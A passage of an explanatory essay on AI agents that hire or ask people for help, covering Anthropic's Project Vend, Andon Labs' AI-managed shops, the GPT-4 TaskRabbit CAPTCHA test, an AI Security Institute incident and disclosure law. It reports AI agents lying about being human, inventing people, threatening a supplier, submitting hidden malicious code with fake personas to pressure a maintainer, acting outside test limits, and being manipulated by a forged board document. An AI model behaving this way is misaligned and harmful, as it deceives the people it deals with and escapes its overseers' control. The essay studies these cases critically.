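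| Platform | May disclaim responsibility in its terms | Screening, accurate labels and stronger escrow |
| Worker | Sees only a fragment | Liability that depends on what they knew, and strict liability for risks that are common knowledge |

Krook also considers punishing the agent itself and rejects the idea as impractical.

Strict liability makes most sense for users. They choose the goal, provide the money and can require the agent to ask before it hires anyone, so the threat of punishment gives them a reason to require this. For workers, the case for liability depends on what counts as common knowledge. Someone who opens a financial account for a stranger has reason to suspect fraud. Photographing a shopfront gives no such reason, so punishing workers for it would deter honest people without making later workers better informed.

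Civil law also has gaps. JURIST asks whom an unpaid worker could sue, since the agent cannot be a party to a contract. The candidates are the developer, the account owner and the platform. It is also unclear whether the worker is an employee. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court gave Uber drivers the rights of "workers", largely because Uber controlled how they did the job, but an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. An agent that specifies every detail of a task strengthens the case for employment, but that case is weaker for someone running a ten-minute errand for a one-time buyer than for a shop's regular staff who take instructions from a model.

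The JURIST commentary borrows a test from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who argued in 1986 that a company could in principle run without any people in it. The test is who actually controls an arrangement, regardless of the paperwork. For a single hire, this points to the user, who set the goal and can call the agent off. For a task divided among many workers, it also points to RentAHuman, which holds the money and can see every listing an account has posted.

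## A shop run by a language model with human hands

A worker hired through RentAHuman does one job and may never hear from the buyer again, but a shop needs people to restock it week after week. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a version of its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The shop was a fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's report on the trial, *Project Vend*, calls the model Claudius.

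### Free questions and paid labour

Claudius had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. This is how the work was divided:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing products and finding suppliers | Claudius, by searching the web |
| Setting prices | Claudius, through the checkout system |
| Answering customers | Claudius, on the office's Slack chat |
| Tracking balances and cash flow | Claudius, in its own notes |
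| Supplying the goods | Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius |
| Restocking and inspecting | Andon Labs staff, for an hourly fee |

Claudius requested physical work from Andon Labs through an email tool that could not send real emails. The fee for this work came out of the balance Claudius was supposed to increase, so it acted as a help price. The published instructions have a placeholder instead of the amount. Questions were free, so Claudius had a financial reason to limit visits but not questions, even though answering questions also takes someone's time.

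The tools that Anthropic lists do not include a camera. To find out whether someone had restocked the fridge, Claudius could ask Andon Labs or pay it for an inspection, but Andon Labs also did the restocking. The only independent source was customers, who could report delays and other problems on Slack. Claudius successfully kept track of its stock, and the report describes no false claims by the restockers. We therefore learn little from the trial about how the model would handle helpers who lie about their work.

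### How the shop lost money

Claudius lost money over the month. The shop's value fell most steeply after Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without doing any research. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, though a six-pack costs $15 online.

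Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, lower prices and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to accept such requests.

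### A restocker who did not exist

Some of Claudius's errors involved things it had made up. For a time, it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. On 31 March, it said it had discussed restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but there was no such person. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon.

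The next morning, Claudius said it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot do this, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security, also invented, in which the confusion was explained as an April Fool's joke. After that, it stopped claiming to be a person.

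The São Paulo planners keep human actions separate from the robot's own. Claudius could work out which tasks needed a person only from its written instructions and notes. It first made up a helper, then treated delivery as something it could do alone. It also threatened to replace Andon Labs, whose staff were the only people filling the fridge. It could not have carried out the threat because its email tool was not real, but with a working one it might have.

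Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. The set-up was partly deceptive, since the instructions told Claudius it was using email when it was really using Slack.

### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the next phase, describes a more successful business. The shop had expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared.

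Claudius now ran on newer models and could always see what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before placing an order. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Claudius still could not pay suppliers directly, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits. It approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

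Cash used the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Suppose each agent wrongly approves half of all bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, a quarter of those requests get past both. If they make the same mistakes, half get past both, and the second agent adds no protection.

It is hard to tell which changes made the shop profitable, because Anthropic kept adjusting the system. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts may have fallen partly because employees asked for them less often.

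### Claims that the model could not see for itself

Claudius learned about its shop through the same Slack messages that customers used to influence it. For example, an employee reported seeing people take items without paying. Claudius offered to message the thieves, although nobody knew who they were, and then tried to hire the employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

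During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed that everyone in one part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control.

The office robots' measure of accuracy assumes that wrong answers are honest mistakes, but a customer may gain by lying. Checking a claim can also cost more than paying it. If a customer wants a refund for a $3 drink they say was missing from the fridge, and sending a person to look costs $5, Claudius loses less by paying, even if the claim is certainly false. If one claim in ten is false, an inspection is worth paying for only when the item costs more than $50. This rule would protect the tungsten cubes, but customers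 who noticed it could keep claiming refunds for drinks they had received.

Some checks can be done without a visit. Claudius could have asked a few of the supposed voters what they had chosen, which would have taken only their time.

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire inventory. In one trick, they used an official-looking document stating that the board had suspended Cash's authority. The two agents discussed the document and accepted it, and everything became free.

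People's influence also prevented mistakes. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and Cash were both ready to agree. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. A model that ignored what customers told it would have kept its stock but might have broken the law, although here too it could have looked up the law online.

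### A shop with employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours.

The founders say they want to find out what such systems can and cannot handle. They told Observer (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026) that they want to improve tests of AI. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. The company does have a product to sell, and in September it opened a waiting list for Pion, a system for handing a business over to agents.

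Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Luna also interviewed applicants for permanent jobs, but did not always tell them that it was an AI. When one candidate remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna replied that it had no face.

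Its control over the staff has limits, because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

| Area | What Luna does | What Andon Labs does |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Design, stock, prices and hours | Lease, permits and starting budget |
| Hiring | Advertisements, interviews and choice of staff | Employment |
| Shifts | Timetable | Arranges pay when Luna cancels a shift |
| Dismissal | Recommendation | Review and the dismissal itself |

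Luna pays one man $24 an hour and two women $22, all without benefits, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna attributed the difference in pay to the man's experience.

Accounts differ on how many of the shop's other decisions Luna makes alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. When tools break or the strategy is unclear, Luna asks "the Board". An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot wrote that people still have to rubber-stamp its decisions. The post was a reply to someone who had asked for logs, which would be better evidence than a model's description of its own work.

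The shop has not made a profit. SFGate reported that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September. It is unclear which costs that figure includes. Observer reported rent of $7,500 a month, so five months' rent would account for $37,500 of the fall, before any wages or stock.

### Photographs and a missing policy

Luna can check on work in more ways than Claudius could, because it can use security cameras and ask staff for photographs, but it can misread the images. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum, again quoted by Slashdot, that Luna repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster in photos of the floor and asks him to remove it. There is no coaster to remove, so each new photograph may lead to the same request. The clerk also sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back, because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended.

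A request can also go wrong after people have fulfilled it correctly. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom, then mistook them for stock and listed them for sale.

Something similar happened before the dismissal that made headlines in August. A worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Luna warned the worker and arranged extra training, but took no action under the worker's contract. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

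The case is therefore weak evidence that a model will fire people on its own. The company's question suggested a judgement that Luna had not reached in months. Lukas Petersson, a founder of the company, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The lost policy could explain the delay, and so could an eagerness to please like the one Anthropic saw in Claudius.

The clerk who ignores some of Luna's requests called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

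### Eggs without a stove

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, managed by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini model. According to Fortune (2026), Mona advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

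Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it also bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches that needed fresh tomatoes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these examples from Andon Labs' account. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

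The staff knew there was no stove, so asking them before ordering would have prevented the problem. Mona learned this only when corrected, after spending the money. A planner would have listed a working stove as a precondition for cooking the eggs and asked about it if it didn't know whether the shop had one.

RentAHuman says it is also running a business of this kind, an "AI-managed laundromat". The company describes it as an experiment to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. Nobody outside the company appears to have reported on the laundromat, so it is unclear which decisions the model makes and whether the business is making any money.

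## Agents that deceive or pressure the person they ask

Some of the people Luna interviewed for shop jobs did not know they were talking to an AI. Three years earlier, a language model told a hired worker it was not a robot when he asked.

### The worker who asked

Before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, an outside group, ARC Evals (now METR), tested whether the model could copy itself and keep running without human support. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, gives an example from these tests. The model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asks him to solve a CAPTCHA. He asks whether it is a robot. It answers that it has a vision impairment, and he sends the solution.

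ARC Evals published a fuller account after the example attracted more attention than the group expected. The account shows how much the researchers supplied.

| Part of the hire | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The idea of hiring a person | Researchers |
| Worker-site account, email address, phone number and a debit card with $250 | Researchers |
| The false name "Mary Brown" | Researchers |
| Operating the website | The model chose each step, and a researcher carried it out by hand |
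| Job description, $20 offer and choice of worker | Model |
| Going back to the same worker for more help | A researcher, who replaced the model's own reasoning |
| The false answer about being a robot | Model |
| Five-star review and 10% tip | Model |

The worker's original job was to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. He did so, but the model met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in, and it planned to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself. The researcher deleted that step and added a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, and when a second appeared, he asked his question. The model wrote in its reasoning, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and then decided to invent an excuse.

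Nobody had told the model to give that answer, but its instructions included a fake name to use, so it had some reason to infer that its operators wanted their identity hidden. The lie didn't get the model past the CAPTCHA, which expired before the model submitted the worker's solution. The researcher didn't want to press the worker further and stopped the test.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the handover to the worker as heavily engineered and notes that ARC Evals found GPT-4 too unreliable to replicate on its own. The case is good evidence that a model from early 2023 could tell a helper a convincing lie, but weak evidence that it would have looked for a helper unprompted.

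### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an agent did look for one unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran seven models on these networks 122 times in total. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

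By these figures, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The first figure therefore does not mean a 21% chance per run.

In the worst case, an agent proposed a change with hidden malicious code to a real open-source program, whose code anyone can read and suggest changes to. The change would be added only if the program's maintainer approved it, so the plan depended on a person with authority the agent lacked. A diagram from AISI's technical paper, reproduced in Willison (2026), indicates that the agent had picked this program by mistake, apparently believing it was connected to the task.

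Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a public warning. A Reuters story, which NDTV published as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, describes what followed. The agent used the account that had proposed the change to deny the charge. It then posted from a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to say the code was clean and press the maintainer to accept it. The diagram that Willison reproduces includes a summary of the model's reasoning, which shows that it timed the second account's post to look like independent feedback. The agent also emailed the program's maintainers under invented names.

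Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by them. The program's creator rejected the change "for security reasons". AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The researchers directed the agent much less here than in the GPT-4 test. They neither told it to contact anybody nor gave it a false name. But the conditions were unusual. AISI had turned on internet access, disabled the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Willison thought the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" in this set-up.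 Anthropic replied, according to Digi24's *Cum a prins un student un agent AI care încerca să saboteze*, that the conditions did not represent any of its production models. The faulty prompt only partly explains the behaviour, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

It is also unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. It reasoned that GitHub, the site hosting the program, was probably real, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it seems to have taken the developers for part of the exercise. AISI calls the evidence so far mixed. Whatever the agent believed, Demir spent part of his week arguing with two people who did not exist. But if it did think the developers were fictional, the incident is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it believed to be real.

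### How well models move people to act

Both agents were trying to get someone to do something. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how good current models and skilled people are at this, using four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told which they were talking to. In the control condition, participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

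| Persuader | How many | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | – | 13.9 |

The debaters had picked the topics, been paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them.

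The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

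The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

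Most requests in a plan, such as asking a colleague to press a lift button, are closer to yes-or-no questions than to requests for a donation of any size. The most relevant figure may therefore be the share of participants who gave anything, which was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. That is a real advantage, but much less striking than the threefold difference in money given.

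The experiment also differs from a request made during a task. The AI's only task was to persuade, and it was told which strategy to use, so the result doesn't show how often an agent with some other goal would start persuading people. The participants had signed up for a paid conversation, which lasted a median of 10 minutes, while a passer-by or a busy maintainer has made no such commitment. Participants risked at most £1, which they had just received, and the donation went to a well-known charity.

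Long messages may also help an agent less when the person can check its claims elsewhere. The false accounts gave Demir detailed explanations of why he was wrong, but he could get a second opinion from a chatbot, while the CAPTCHA worker had only the chat to check. Demir's is only one case, though, and even he had doubts.

### What makes a request legitimate

Earlier cases relied on the helper's freedom to refuse as a protection. That freedom is worth little if the person is deciding on false information. A request is legitimate if it meets three conditions:

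1. The helper knows who is asking and for what. This includes whether a program wrote the message and whose interests it serves.
2. The helper can refuse at no cost.
3. The helper can see the likely effects of helping.

An office robot outside a lift meets all three fairly easily, while the two incidents do much worse. People at the lift can see that they are dealing with a robot, they can walk past, and pressing the button brings the lift.

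| Condition | Hired worker, 2023 | Maintainer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows who asks | No. A false name, then a false answer to a direct question | No. Several invented people |
| Knows for what | Partly. The job description was accurate about the account | No. The agent presented harmful code as a repair |
| Can refuse at no cost | Nearly | Yes in form, but under pressure |
| Can see the effects | No | Only by inspecting the code |

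The agent never threatened the worker, and he could have turned down the extra puzzles, but refusing might have put at risk the review of work he had already finished. The site's log shows that he had asked for that review four minutes before the agent came back with its new request. People who decline a job expect to go without the pay for it, but losing the reward for an earlier job as well is a penalty for saying no. An agent should therefore settle the first job before it asks for anything else, so that the person can answer freely.

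The false second opinion put pressure on the maintainer. Someone can refuse a stranger's change and lose nothing, but refusing it after an apparently independent engineer has checked it risks looking unreasonable. Anyone who objects also risks looking like a false accuser, which worried Demir. Inventing the engineer therefore broke two conditions, because it misled people about who was asking and made refusal harder.

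The conditions also depend on one another. The worker knew he was helping someone get past a check meant to keep programs out. This would have been a kindness if "Mary" were a person with poor eyesight, but helping a program defeated the purpose of the check. So the false answer about identity also hid the effect of his help.

The third condition requires the helper to have any facts the agent has that a reasonable person would want before agreeing. It cannot require perfect foresight, but even this modest requirement is not met when an agent splits a task so finely that no worker can tell what it is for. The agent or its user would then have to state the purpose, because nobody else knows it.

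### If people help less once they know

One objection to requiring honest requests is that they get less help than deceptive ones. Opening a door for a robot harms no one, so on this view the robot has no reason to accept more refusals.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, describes a recurring "machine penalty", in which people cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. It cites a 2019 study in which people cooperated less with a cooperative bot once they knew it was a bot. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The partner was always a program, but men cooperated 58.4% of the time when told it was a human, 51.1% when told it was a language model and 42.4% when told it was a rule-based program.

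Disclosing the use of AI does not always make people less receptive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The literature summary in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) says that labels can make people sceptical, particularly if they feel misled, but that customer-service chatbots did not necessarily become less helpful when they identified themselves. In *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, heavy use of AI made people less willing to back a project, but more explicit disclosure of that use made them more willing. None of this research measured whether people would open a door or run an errand for an agent, so it is unknown how much of that help an agent would lose by disclosing that it is an AI.

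If the men's figures carried over to requests for help, an agent posing as a person would need about 1.7 requests for each favour, and one that admitted to being a language model would need about 2. The honest agent would then make one extra request for every four favours, which seems manageable for a robot in a corridor. An agent that deceives people who would refuse if they knew the truth gets help they had not really agreed to give.

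This still gives a planner a reason to conceal what it is. With a help price of 20, the extra quarter of a request adds about 5 to the expected cost of each favour, and with a price of 100 it adds about 25. Raising the price to spare people interruptions therefore also strengthens the incentive to lie, much as it encourages silent steering. A penalty for lying would have to grow with the help price to cancel this out. A safer design leaves deceptive requests off the list of available actions, so the planner never considers them. This is harder to enforce for a language model that writes its own messages, because it has no such list.

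### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules on manipulation and on disclosure. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, if the following are also true:

- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
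- It leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The lie to the TaskRabbit worker would probably fall outside this ban even if it happened in the EU today, because it is hard to see how solving two puzzles caused significant harm. The maintainer's case involved a real risk of serious harm, but the maintainer refused, so the deception did not produce the decision the agent wanted. The word "purposefully" is also hard to apply when a model lies without being instructed to, because it is unclear whose purpose counts.

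Article 50 covers disclosure and has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed, must design any system intended to interact directly with people so that it tells them, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. This isn't required where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, which would cover most robots in corridors but not a chat on a job site. Breaches can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €35 million or 7% for the banned practices. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

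The duty covers only part of the first condition for a legitimate request, because an agent could disclose that it is an AI without saying whom it works for or why it is asking for help. The duty also depends on what the provider intended the system to do. A customer-service bot is plainly meant to talk to people, but a coding agent that decides to email a stranger may not be. Because the duty falls on the provider, it doesn't clearly apply to a user who tells an agent to pose as a person.

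Outside the EU, the rules are narrower. The UK has no general duty for software to identify itself. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only when the purpose is to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law also applies only if whoever uses the bot intended to mislead, which would be hard to show if the model made up the lie. This leaves the same gap in responsibility that Krook found in criminal law.

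The agents run by AISI, a British public body, acted between 25 and 28 July 2026, a few days before the EU's disclosure duty took effect. Their false identities were instead subject to GitHub's own rules. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, and it suspended the invented accounts.
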